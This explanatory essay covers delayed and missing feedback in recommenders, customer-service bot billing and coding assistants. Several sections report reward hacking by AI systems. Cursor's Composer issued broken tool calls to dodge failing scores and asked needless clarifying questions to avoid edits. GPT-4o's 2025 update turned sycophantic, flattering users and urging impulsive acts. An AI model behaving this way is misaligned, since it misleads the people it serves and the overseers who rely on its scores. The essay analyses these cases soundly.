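*Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) proposed using each day of listening data as it arrives. A bandit is an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the results, and this one is called impatient because it doesn't wait for the final result. A second *Impatient Bandits* paper (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) developed the method further and tested it on Spotify's users.

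For each show, the algorithm keeps an estimate of how much people will listen on each of the 60 days, and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. It bases its first estimates on older shows, whose full 60 days are known. It also uses their data to estimate how listening on one day relates to listening on later days, so a strong first week raises the estimate for every later week.

Suppose people who discover an average show listen on 5 of the next 60 days, with a standard deviation of 2 days across shows. An average of 30% of new listeners return in the first week, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across shows, and the two measures have a correlation of 0.8. A new show gets 45%, which is 1.5 standard deviations above average. If thousands of people have tried it, the estimate of its listening days rises to 5 + 0.8 × 1.5 × 2, or 7.4, and the uncertainty falls from 2 days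 to 1.2. If only about 20 people have tried it, half of the difference from average is probably luck, so the estimate rises only to 6.2 days and the uncertainty falls only to about 1.6.

The algorithm uses Thompson sampling. Before each recommendation, it draws a random value for every show from that show's range of plausible values, then recommends the show with the highest draw. A show with an uncertain estimate sometimes gets a high draw, so people try it and the algorithm learns more about it.

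In simulations with real listening records for 200 shows, Zhang and colleagues compared the impatient algorithm with one that waited the full 60 days and one that looked only at whether people came back the day after discovering a show. The next-day signal was a poor guide, and the algorithm that used it kept making bad choices throughout. The one that waited did about as badly for the first 60 days and then improved. The impatient algorithm did almost as well as one that could see all 60 days immediately, but it lost most of its advantage when the researchers removed what it had learned from older shows.

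They then ran a two-month A/B test with hundreds of millions of users on a row of podcast suggestions on Spotify's home page. Both versions ranked shows by

P(discovery) × E(active days in the next 60 | discovery),

where a discovery means that someone listens to a show for the first time. A show that 10% of people try and then listen to on 3 days scores 0.30, and one that 6% try and listen to on 8 days scores 0.48. The existing version could estimate the second part only from discoveries at least 60 days old and gave newer shows a standard value. The new version updated it from partial data. It did not try out uncertain shows on purpose, so the live test was of the forecasts and not of the full bandit.

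Earlier tests at Spotify had shown that the existing version worked better than ranking shows only by the chance of a discovery. Zhang and colleagues report that the new version improved substantially on the existing one, and Spotify adopted the method after this and later tests.

Netflix relies more on historical data. It generally trains its recommendations on signals such as plays and thumbs ratings, which *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) describes as proxies for long-term retention. In one of its newer ranking models, described in *GenRec* (2026), Netflix weights each training example by a "proxy reward". Separate models use historical data to estimate this reward, based on how strongly each kind of engagement correlates with long-term outcomes. For example, if a finished film gets a weight of 2 and an abandoned one gets 0.2, the finished film counts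 ten times as much in training.

This avoids any delay, because the link to the long-term outcome comes from earlier members. But that link is a correlation and has the same weakness as the saved recipes. People who finish films may be the ones who would have kept their subscription anyway. The 95% agreement between Netflix's two-week and two-month decisions doesn't rule this out, because it concerns whole product changes, not the weights of individual plays.

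### Watching more and enjoying it less

Most of these methods still treat more use as better, at least over a long enough period. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how this assumption can fail even for a company that only wants to make its users happy. In the paper's model, people have impulses that conflict with what they want on reflection, and the company sees only how much they watch.

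In a simplified example, someone opens a video app that has ten videos they will be glad to have seen, each worth 2 points to them. After those ten, nothing is worth watching, but each time a video ends there is a 50% chance that they watch another on impulse. Every video, good or bad, takes time that would have been worth 1 point if spent on something else. On average they watch one extra video, so they watch 11 in total and come out 9 points ahead.

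| | Good videos | Chance of watching another on impulse | Videos watched on average | Net value to the viewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original app | 10 | 50% | 11 | 9 |
| More good videos | 15 | 50% | 16 | 14 |
| More tempting videos | 10 | 86% | 16 | 4 |
| Even more tempting videos | 10 | 95% | 29 | −9 |

The second and third versions look identical to a company that counts videos, and both look better than the original. But one has made the viewer happier and the other less happy, so whether more engagement is good for users depends on what kind of change produced it. The fourth version has the highest count until the viewer realizes that opening the app is a mistake and deletes it. In Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's model, engagement likewise rises steadily until people suddenly quit "cold turkey".

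Time spent doesn't show value without other evidence about why people stayed. *CLEAR* (2026) gives an example from Instagram, where users can declare their interests. Videos recommended based on a declared interest got likes 11.55% of the time, compared with 9.90% for other recommendations. When people used the controls for saying what they wanted to see, positive taps outnumbered negative ones by 6.4 to 1 on these videos, compared with 3 to 1 on the others. Yet people spent 10% less time on each of them and skipped them slightly more often. The comparison wasn't randomized, and the videos may have differed in other ways, such as length. Still, ranking by time alone would have ranked lower the videos that people seemed to like more.

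### When the long-term goal is still more use

Sixty days of listening is a better goal than a click, but it still measures how much people use Spotify. Netflix's retention and Meta's sessions per user also measure use. Even the surveys can end up favoring greater use, depending on how a company chooses its questions.

Bakhshi and colleagues compared three survey questions for predicting whether someone would watch videos the next day. Including people's answers to the question about returning for similar posts raised accuracy from 78% to 83%. Asking whether the video was worth their time, or whether it matched their interests, made no significant difference. A company that picks the question that best predicts viewing will therefore choose the one about returning, although the one about whether the video was worth their time is closer to what viewers care about.

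The interest question that Meta now uses on Facebook measures more than use. Ranking by the answers also seems to have improved retention, which is possible even if a single answer doesn't predict whether that person returns tomorrow. But Meta still presents retention and engagement as the main evidence that the change worked.

Some platforms have tried to measure broader effects. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major ranking change that it said would promote "meaningful social interaction", and found no difference in general well-being between people who had received the change and those who had not. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes usually move such measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. With 3,000 answers in each group, the margin of error is also about 0.05, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 77,000 per group. A large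 platform could collect that many answers, but not for each of the thousands of changes it tests every year. Narrower questions have worked better. One platform found that it could reduce teenagers' unwanted contact from strangers, though raising their general well-being was much harder.

YouTube's account of its own system mentions nights people spent watching random videos when they could have been learning a language. A viewer can give a language lesson five stars as soon as it ends, and a model can predict how other viewers would rate it. But YouTube would have to ask again months later to find out whether the viewer learned to speak the language.

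## Customer-service bots that count silence as a solved problem

When a customer asks an online shop how to return a jacket, the best result is for them to read the answer, leave and send the jacket back. Customers who give up also leave, often without saying so. Search engineers faced the same ambiguity with searches that ended without a click. For customer-service bots, how a company counts silence also affects the bill, because some bot makers charge for each problem solved.

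### What Fin counts as a resolution

Businesses use Fin, a bot made by the software company Intercom, to answer customers by chat, email or phone. Intercom counts two kinds of resolution. In a confirmed resolution, the customer says that the answer helped, for example by writing "Ok thanks". In an assumed resolution, the customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help. Intercom charges the business $0.99 for either kind, at most once per conversation.

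| What happens in a chat | Does Intercom charge? |
|---|---|
| The customer says the answer helped | Yes |
| The customer gets an answer and leaves without a word | Yes |
| The customer gets an answer, is frustrated and leaves without saying so | Yes |
| The customer asks for a person and Fin transfers them | Usually not |
| Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer never replies | No |
| Fin only responds to a greeting | No |
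| The customer returns to the same conversation for more help | No, Intercom removes the charge |

Intercom also charges $0.99 when Fin completes a procedure that the business designed to end with a transfer to staff. Some businesses have Fin collect details before it transfers anyone. If a customer asks for a person but stops replying before giving those details, Intercom counts the conversation as resolved.

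According to Fin's pricing page, when a business uses Fin with another company's support software, a conversation becomes an assumed resolution after 24 hours of silence. The rule is looser for phone calls, which cost $1.99. A call counts as resolved if the caller gets at least one answer and the call then ends for any reason, which would include a lost signal.

Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate* gives Fin's average resolution rate as 76% across 12,000 businesses. The guide doesn't separate confirmed from assumed resolutions, so the figure doesn't show how many customers said they had been helped. It also warns buyers that "containment", the share of conversations that end without a transfer to staff, can include customers who gave up. Customers whose problems are assumed resolved may also have given up, yet Fin's *Resolution Rate* defines the rate as the percentage of inquiries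 "fully resolved".

### Zendesk's 72 hours and AI check

Zendesk waits until a customer has gone 72 hours without following up, then uses a language model to assess from the conversation whether the bot handled the request satisfactorily. It charges for conversations that pass, which it calls verified resolutions, but not for the rest, which it calls contained resolutions.

This is better than charging for every silent customer, since the model can detect when a bot answered the wrong question. But the model can evaluate only the text. If someone's internet connection keeps failing and the bot suggests a plausible way to reset the router, the conversation looks the same whether or not the reset works. Zendesk says that businesses pay only for outcomes that are "genuinely, confirmably resolved", but a transcript can't confirm that the customer's problem was fixed.

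The guide to Fin points out that a company has a conflict of interest when it uses its own AI to decide which conversations it can charge for. This is a fair criticism of Zendesk, but Intercom charges for assumed resolutions without requiring an AI to check them.

Zendesk also reports more successes than it bills for. Until May 2026, its automated resolution rate counted only verified resolutions. It now counts contained resolutions too, according to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026). Suppose 450 of a business's 1,000 conversations end in verified resolutions and 150 in contained ones. Its reported rate rises from 45% to 60%, although the bot is no better than before. Zendesk told businesses to expect an increase, and it still charges only for verified resolutions.

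### What customers say when Fin asks

Intercom's Fin often ends an answer by asking "Was that helpful?" Intercom counts a yes as a confirmed resolution, a no as an unresolved problem, and no reply as an assumed resolution. Intercom's *Was that helpful?* (2025) calls confirmed resolutions more valuable because the customer gave a clear signal. It doesn't report what share of customers answer the question. Intercom's separate satisfaction survey gets ratings for only 8% of conversations, according to Fin's *Why an AI-driven Customer Experience Score will replace human-surveyed CSAT*.

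The 2025 study tested how well a small language model can interpret the replies. Intercom trained it on 900,000 exchanges between Fin and customers, labeled by the larger model that Fin already used. In 96.5% of 99,000 test exchanges, the two models agreed on whether the feedback was positive, negative or absent.

Intercom then had Claude Sonnet 4 independently label 5,000 of the exchanges. Claude's labels matched 86% of the larger model's positive labels. Of the replies Claude labeled negative, the larger model had also labeled 77% negative. The small model did about as well, and Intercom concluded that the small model could do the job more cheaply in English. In one exchange, a customer who needed a card unlocked replied "Yes please" to an offer of human help, and the larger model counted the reply as praise for the answer.

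So some confirmed resolutions are probably misreadings, although Claude may have been wrong in some of these cases. The study also didn't test whether customers who said yes had their problems solved. Someone who thanks a bot for instructions may not have tried them yet.

Intercom has also built an AI score that rates every conversation from 1 to 5, based on whether the bot or staff resolved the issue, how the customer seemed to feel and the quality of the service. Experienced support staff rated 2,000 conversations for comparison, and the AI had an F-score of 0.8. An F-score combines the share of the AI's positive calls that are right with the share of true positives it finds. The AI rated Fin's conversations higher than customers did in surveys. Fin's article attributes this to people's bias against bots and cites a study that found such a bias. Another possible reason is that customers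 know when an answer didn't work, while the AI and the support staff see only what the customer wrote.

### Customers who leave a queue without saying so

Businesses had trouble interpreting silence before they used AI. When customers contact human staff by text, they often wait in a queue, and many can type their question while they wait. Some leave without closing the chat window, so a staff member eventually replies and gets no answer. Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers*, call this silent abandonment. In the logs, these customers look the same as people who read the reply, got what they needed and didn't say thank you. As far as the researchers know, all companies count both groups as served.

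At 17 companies, between 3% and 70% of conversations were ambiguous in this way, with an average of 22%. These figures are upper limits on silent abandonment, since some of the customers did get help. Other companies don't let customers type until a staff member is free, so anyone who then writes nothing has almost certainly left. *Silent Abandonment in Contact Centers* (Castellanos, Yom-Tov and Goldberg, 2023) found that about two-thirds of the people who abandoned the queue at such companies did so silently.

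To separate the ambiguous cases, Castellanos and colleagues studied about 332,000 customer conversations from a US telecommunications company in May 2017. Only 5.1% of customers had closed the window while waiting, but another 24.4% of conversations were ambiguous. The researchers read a random sample of 650 ambiguous conversations and judged that in 308 of them, or 47%, the customer had left before the reply.

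The researchers then trained a classifier to make the same judgment from the words in the conversation, the time the customer had waited and the time the staff member had spent. Customers who had left tended to write more urgently. The classifier correctly classified 91 of 100 conversations held out of training. It labeled 52% of all the ambiguous conversations as silent abandonment, which is 12.6% of the company's conversations. Adding the customers who closed the window brings the share who abandoned the queue to 17.7%, more than three times what the company had counted. Using the hand-read sample's 47% instead of 52% gives 16.7%, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on the classifier.

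Staff spent an average of 20 minutes trying to reach each customer who had silently left. Because each staff member can handle only a few chats at once, these conversations used about 15% of the company's capacity.

We can't use these percentages to estimate how many of Fin's assumed resolutions are failures. The customers in this study left before anyone replied, while Intercom charges when a customer goes silent only if Fin has already answered.

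### How silence distorts estimates of patience

To decide how many staff it needs, a company has to know how long customers are willing to wait. A customer who gets help after 20 minutes was willing to wait at least that long, while one who had silently left by then was not. When the company can't tell which happened, its choice of which to assume greatly changes its estimate of customers' patience.

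| How the ambiguous customers are treated | Estimated average patience |
|---|---|
| All got help | 166–188 minutes |
| All abandoned the queue | 13–28 minutes |
| Researchers read a sample and decide | 82 minutes |
| Expectation-maximization | 81 minutes |

The ranges in the first two rows come from two estimation methods. Counting everyone as helped makes customers look about twice as patient as they are, because it treats people who left as people who would have waited longer.

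Expectation-maximization, which Chapelle also used for late purchases, gives each ambiguous customer a probability of having left. If patience follows an exponential distribution and the current estimate of its average is 80 minutes, the chance that someone leaves within 20 minutes is 1 − e^(−20/80), or 22%. The algorithm counts an ambiguous customer who waited 20 minutes as 22% of a person who left and 78% of a person who got help, then updates its patience estimate and repeats.

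The result is close to the estimate from the hand-read sample. The company had told customers to go on with their day while they waited, which may explain the long average of 81 minutes. The method also assumes that customers are equally likely to close the window whether the wait is long or short, and Castellanos and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence for this.

### A success rate between 30% and 70%

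A business can also work out how much its bot's success rate depends on the silent customers. Suppose the bot handles 1,000 conversations. In 300, the customer confirms that the answer helped, and in 400, the customer gets an answer and leaves silently. The bot passes the other 300 to staff.

If the bot solved every silent customer's problem, its success rate is 70%, and if it solved none, the rate is 30%. With p as the share of silent customers whose problem it solved, the rate is

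(300 + 400p)/1,000 = 0.3 + 0.4p.

The two extremes are called bounds. They hold no matter why people stay silent, as long as the confirmations are correct and a conversation passed to staff counts as a failure for the bot.

The business can narrow the range by drawing a random sample of the silent conversations and finding out what happened in each one. If the bot solved 70% of them, the overall rate is 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 58%. With a sample of 100, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points for the silent group but only 3.6 for the overall rate, because the silent group is 40% of the total.

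The audit has to be complete for this to work. Suppose the business learns the outcome for only 60 of the 100, and 42 of those had their problem solved. That is also 70% of the known outcomes, but the other 40 could all be failures or all be successes. The share solved in the whole sample is therefore between 42% and 82%, and the bot's overall rate is between 47% and 63%, even before allowing for sampling error.

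These bounds matter when a business chooses between bots. Suppose a second bot gets 450 confirmations, has 100 silent customers and passes 450 conversations to staff. Its true rate is between 45% and 55%. Counting silence as success puts the first bot ahead, by 70% to 55%. If the first bot solved 70% of its silent customers' problems, its true rate is 58% and it is the better bot. But if it solved only 30% of them, its true rate is 42%, and the second bot is better even if it solved none of its own silent customers' problems.

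### Looking for evidence outside the conversation

Intercom removes a charge if the customer returns to the same conversation, but an email, call or new chat creates a separate record. In *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, a post on Intercom's user forum, evidueMaker (2026) asked whether anyone had measured how often this happens. The poster disclosed an interest in building a product to audit resolutions. Nobody who replied gave a rate, but one user described how to calculate it.

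The business exports the conversations that Fin resolved, with the time and the customer's email address or account number for each. It also exports its emails, calls and other chats, and puts the addresses and phone numbers into one format. It then searches for customers who made contact on another channel within 72 hours, and repeats the search with a seven-day window. Someone reads a sample of the matches to see which are about the same problem, since a customer may come back with a new question.

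Suppose 60 of the 700 customers in the earlier example who confirmed or stayed silent make contact again within 72 hours, 30 of them about the same problem. If all 30 had been silent, the upper bound falls from 70% to 67%. The lower bound stays at 30%, because customers who don't come back may have given up or switched to another company. A longer window finds more failures, since a customer who expects a refund within ten days has no reason to complain on the third.

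Refunds allow a more direct check. Fin can take actions such as issuing refunds or canceling subscriptions, and another user in the thread pointed out that a customer may leave happy after reading that their refund is on its way, even if it never went through. That user suggested comparing such conversations with the records of a payment service such as Stripe. Intercom doesn't charge when Fin's procedure fails to complete, but payment records would also show failures that Fin's software didn't detect. This check can overturn both confirmed and assumed resolutions. Nobody in the thread reported finding a missing refund this way.

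### What businesses report about Fin

Some businesses have read through Fin's resolved conversations themselves. In a May 2025 forum post, bosbeest (2025), in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, reported that Fin had taken part in 40 conversations over four weeks and counted 16 as resolved. According to bosbeest, Fin had not solved the problem in nine of these. That would leave seven real resolutions and a rate of 17.5% instead of 40%. (The post says 12.5%, which seems to be a mistake.)

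A user in the thread that evidueMaker started had a much better experience. Their business has about 2,000 conversations a month, and several audits typically found only a handful that Fin had counted as resolved while the customer was still struggling. In most of these, the user said, Fin had given a good answer that the customer didn't follow or didn't like. Another user had also occasionally seen Fin count a conversation as resolved when the customer was still struggling, and blamed how the business had set Fin up.

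These are forum reports that nobody has checked, and people who have had trouble are more likely to start a thread. The two businesses may also have judged different things. If Fin gives correct instructions that a customer can't follow, someone auditing the answer will find no error, but the customer still has the problem.

The complaint from bosbeest was partly about billing when a staff member steps in. Intercom had said at an event that it wouldn't charge for a conversation if a staff member replied after Fin. In the thread, Intercom employees said that statement was a mistake. A staff reply cancels the charge only if the customer has asked for more help. The employees apologized and said the company was considering feedback on how it measures resolutions.

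Each rule gives one side a reason to cheat. If any staff reply canceled the charge, a business could avoid paying by having someone send a short message after every answer. Under the current rule, Intercom earns $0.99 when a dissatisfied customer leaves quietly, so it would earn more if asking for a person became harder. A random audit could determine the bill instead. In the example with 1,000 conversations, the business would pay $693 for 700 resolutions under Intercom's rule. If both sides accepted an audit showing that Fin had solved 70% of the silent customers' problems, the business would pay for 580 resolutions, or about $574.

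## Coding assistants and whether accepted code survives

A coding assistant's work stays in the user's files, so the code editor can often check a week later whether a function the assistant wrote is still there. A shop, by contrast, may never find out whether its bot's instructions helped someone return a jacket. Developers also keep their projects in version control, which records who changed each line and when, so anyone can make the same check on a public project.

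The company behind the assistant can therefore look at the result more than once.

| Signal | When it arrives | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The developer accepts a suggestion | Seconds | The developer deletes or rewrites it soon afterward |
| The code is still in the file | Minutes to months | Nobody has noticed that it is wrong |
| The tests pass | Minutes | Faults the tests don't cover, and code that is hard to maintain |
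| The project merges the change | Hours to weeks | Faults the reviewer overlooked, if anyone reviewed it |
| Nobody has had to fix it | Months | Defects that nobody has found yet |

Merging a change means adding it to the project's main version. Developers usually propose a change in a pull request, which others can review before the merge.

### Rewarding accepted suggestions

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI. Its Tab model predicts a developer's next edit and suggests it, and the developer accepts by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how the company trains the model on whether developers accept its suggestions. Unwanted suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing.

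In their simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the developer accepts with probability p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an average reward of −0.15. The model therefore maximizes its reward by showing a suggestion only when the chance is above 25%. Rewards of 0.5 for acceptance and −0.5 for rejection would raise that threshold to 50%. The threshold applies to each suggestion, so the overall acceptance rate will be higher than the threshold. If half the suggestions shown have a 30% chance and half have a 70% chance, developers accept 50%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on whether the model could go on to suggest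 edits elsewhere in the code.

Training makes high-reward suggestions more likely and low-reward ones less likely. The calculation for each update is correct only for suggestions from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before the next training step. Releasing a version and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If developers accepted 300 of the old model's 1,000 suggestions, they would accept about 303 of the new model's 790. They would get about as much useful code as before, with about 30% fewer unwanted suggestions.

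A higher acceptance rate can also come with less accepted code. GitHub, which makes the coding assistant Copilot, reports that one update to Copilot's edit suggestions made them appear 24.5% less often and raised their acceptance rate by 26.5%, which implies about 4% fewer accepted suggestions. That may still be an improvement, since developers had complained about too many suggestions, but the acceptance rate alone can't show whether it is.

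### From accepted code to code that stays

GitHub originally optimized Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company later realized that this could favor many short, simple suggestions. It now also measures how many of the accepted characters stay in the code. This measure could favor padding, since developers may not bother to delete a harmless comment. An early version of GitHub's model learned to write longer suggestions with too many comments, and the company added a penalty for unnecessary ones.

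Acceptance also depends on who sees the suggestion. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that a suggestion was more likely to be accepted when the developer and project had accepted a larger share of past suggestions. A/B tests balance these habits between groups, but a manager who compares two teams by acceptance rate is partly comparing their habits.

Cursor tracks code for longer with a measure it calls Keep Rate. Heule and Katz define it in *Continually improving our agent harness* as the share of an agent's proposed changes that remain in the user's code after fixed periods. An agent is a model that can read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. Cursor also uses a language model to read what the user writes next. The agent probably failed if the user pastes in an error message, and probably succeeded if they move on to the next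 feature.

Code can also survive because developers check it less. Hyrax (2026), a company that sells code-review software, cites Cursor's figures showing that the share of AI-written code still present after 60 minutes rose from 76% to 81% in the first half of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of agents' changes that developers committed (recorded in the project's history) without first accepting them by hand rose to 36.3%. Either better code or less checking could explain the higher survival rate.

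### A new version every five hours

In 2026, Cursor extended this kind of training to its agent model, Composer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues call the method "real-time reinforcement learning (RL)". Companies usually train coding agents in simulated projects, which can imitate a computer well but not the person using it. Cursor instead collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from real sessions and converts users' responses into rewards. It then updates the model, checks it on test tasks and releases it if it hasn't become worse. The cycle takes about five hours.

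Cursor compared the results with the existing version of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

The changes in the first two rows are small, and Cursor published neither the starting rates nor the margins of error. For example, if 80% of edits stayed before and the change is relative, about 82% stay now. Dissatisfied messages could also become rarer because more people give up without writing, but then we would expect fewer edits to stay, and more did. A more serious limitation is that Cursor trains on users' responses, probably including some of those in the table. The test shows that training improved these signals, but not that the code has fewer defects.

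Cursor doesn't retrain all its models this way. In the forum thread *Extreme fluctuations in Composer 2 performance* (2026), the company told a user that Composer 2 stays the same from day to day. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training the model in simulated sessions.

### Avoiding a bad score by leaving no score

Jackson and colleagues report two cases in which Composer learned to avoid bad scores without doing better work. Both were missing-data problems.

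The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because it never received a negative reward for doing so.

Suppose an agent gets 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, and can solve 90 of the easy tasks and 20 of the hard ones. Each solved task scores 1 and each failure scores −1.

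| | Tries every task | Issues broken calls on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 110 | 90 |
| Average score if broken calls are discarded | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Average score if broken calls count as failures | 0.1 | −0.1 |

With the hard tasks missing, the less useful agent looks much better. Broken calls also become more common, even without earning a reward. Training makes failed attempts less likely but does not penalize broken calls, because they are discarded. Since the probabilities of everything the model might do must add up to 100%, some of the probability removed from failed attempts shifts to broken calls.

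The outcomes were missing not at random, as in Yahoo's data, where listeners chose which songs to rate. Here, though, the model's own output determined which outcomes went missing, so training could make the problem worse. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and scoring them as negative examples.

The second case was harder to spot. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, so it got no penalty for code it didn't write. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. If an edit scores 1 when it stays and −1 when it doesn't, an edit with a 30% chance of staying has an expected score of −0.4. A question scores 0, so asking scores higher even when the request is clear.

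Tab also gets a reward of 0 for showing no suggestion, which makes sense because a developer who is typing hasn't asked for anything and loses little if none appears. But someone who has asked an agent to fix a bug still has the bug if the agent only asks questions. Meta had the opposite problem with its chat model, where training on thumbs-up ratings discouraged useful questions.

Jackson and colleagues say that without a correction, Composer's rate of editing would have fallen sharply. Cursor noticed the decline by monitoring that rate and changed the reward until the rate stabilized, but it hasn't published the new formula. A possible fix is to give a question the score of the edit that follows, minus 0.1 for the interruption. If the user's answer raises the chance that the edit stays from 30% to 80%, asking scores 0.5 on average, while editing without asking scores −0.4. If the request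 was already clear and the answer changes nothing, asking lowers the score by 0.1. Questions that users never answer would also need a negative score, or the model could again avoid a penalty by asking them.

Other developers discard attempts that run past a length limit, which can create a similar loophole. Cursor's technical report cites one team that found this practice made answers grow longer too quickly. In small tests, Cursor saw no benefit from discarding long attempts, and it kept them in Composer 2's training.

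### Fewer but clearer judgments

Most of Composer's interactions are short, and Cursor gets feedback within an hour of a suggested edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work alone for longer, with users returning every few hours or less often. Feedback will then be rarer but "crisper", because the user will be judging a complete result instead of a single edit.

This should make each judgment more informative about whether the task succeeded, but less informative about which step was responsible. If an agent makes 50 edits and the program then crashes, the user's complaint doesn't identify the bad edit. Feedback would also be rarer, and the method already needs large batches of data because the rewards are noisy. And if judgments take longer than five hours to arrive, many will be about a version that Cursor has already replaced. Cursor could slow the cycle down or correct for the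 delay, as advertising companies do for late purchases.

### Passing the tests and getting merged

Tests give a quick result without waiting for the user, but they check only what their writers thought to test. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written changes without knowing who had written them. Its main analysis used only changes that had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark. METR estimates that maintainers would not merge about half of such changes.

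That estimate adjusts for the maintainers' strictness. When they reviewed human-written changes that the projects had already merged, they accepted only 68%. Some AI-written changes were poorly written, while others didn't fix the problem or broke something else. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and they had no chance to revise their work after a review, as human developers normally do.

Whether a project merges a change also depends on how carefully people review it. Cursor reports that in June 2026, projects merged between 59% and 67% of the pull requests its cloud agents opened, depending on conversation length. If a company used merges as a training reward, its model could score higher on projects that merge everything unread.

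*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a dataset of almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who agreed to have them recorded. Of the code that agents produced, 59.4% made it into a commit. When agents wrote practically all the committed code, 65.0% of their output survived, compared with 55.9% when people and agents wrote it together. But the code written almost entirely by agents introduced about 3.2 times as many security vulnerabilities per line. Training on survival alone would therefore favor the style of work that produces more vulnerabilities.

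Sessions can be missing from this dataset too. A language model rated the recorded sessions 73.2 out of 100 on average for success. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 20% of all sessions were abandoned and missing from the data, and each deserved a zero, the true average would be 58.6.

### Following merged code for months

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) used the history of 215 public projects to follow 648,959 lines of merged code for at least five months. By the end of 2025, people or agents had changed 28.0% of the agent-written lines and 34.5% of the human-written ones. At any given time, an unchanged agent-written line was 17% less likely to be changed than an unchanged human-written line in the same project.

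These figures weight every pull request equally. When each line counted equally instead, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The weighting matters because a few pull requests are enormous. If one pull request adds 10,000 lines that someone reformats a week later, and 99 others add ten lines each that nobody changes, 91% of the lines have changed but only 1% of the pull requests have.

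The same researchers tried 88 combinations of such choices in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026). When they counted each line as independent evidence, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed that people changed code from Devin, an agent that works largely on its own, sooner than human code. Only three did once the researchers allowed for lines in the same project often changing together, which is no more than they found after shuffling the labels at random.

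Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, studied why code changes. They followed 182 projects for about a year, and 75.8% of agent-written lines survived, compared with 65.6% of human-written ones. But the agents' lines were newer on average and had had less time to change, which is another case of censoring. After Xia and Miller accounted for censoring and compared code within projects, the difference in overall survival was not significant.

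The agents' lines did need more repairs. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of them and 2.7% of the human-written lines. Overall, the rate of corrective changes was 49% higher for the agents' lines, though the uncertainty range is 5% to 112%. Keep Rate would barely reflect this difference, because most code changes aren't bug fixes.

That finding is less certain than it seems, because when Rahman and colleagues applied the same study design to their own data, the result for bug fixes depended on how they identified them. Their earlier study had found that bug fixes made up similar shares of the changes to agent-written and human-written code.

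Defects can survive along with the code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) tracked problems that AI-written changes had introduced and found that 22.7% were still in the latest version of the software, including 4,893 that were more than nine months old. A system that rewards surviving code would count the lines containing those problems as successes.

### More code and finished software

Developers who accept more suggestions tend to feel more productive. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) cites a study in which acceptance rate predicted perceived productivity better than other measures did. But feeling more productive doesn't mean developers finish tasks sooner. In an experiment in early 2025, METR randomly allowed or banned AI for each task, and experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use it.

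METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools and estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers from the first study and 4% less for new recruits. Neither result was statistically significant. The estimates probably understate the benefit, because 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. The tasks where AI helped most were therefore more likely to be missing from the data.

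In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised commits by 180%, the number of projects people worked on by 50%, and software releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing changes.

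They also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had grown, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. Either many of the additional apps aren't very good, or people haven't found them yet.

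## ChatGPT, ratings given on the spot and the sycophantic update of 2025

A code editor can check a week later whether a function is still in the file, but OpenAI has no similar check when someone asks ChatGPT whether to quit their job. It mostly has reactions from the conversation itself, including users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. In April 2025, the company added a reward based on those ratings to ChatGPT's training and withdrew the resulting model within days.

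### The April 2025 update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals. Some reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, and others whether users like it. The update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, included newer data, changes to how ChatGPT uses what it remembers about a person, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

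The new version was sycophantic, meaning it gave people pleasing answers even when those answers didn't help them. Besides flattering them, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that when one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential".

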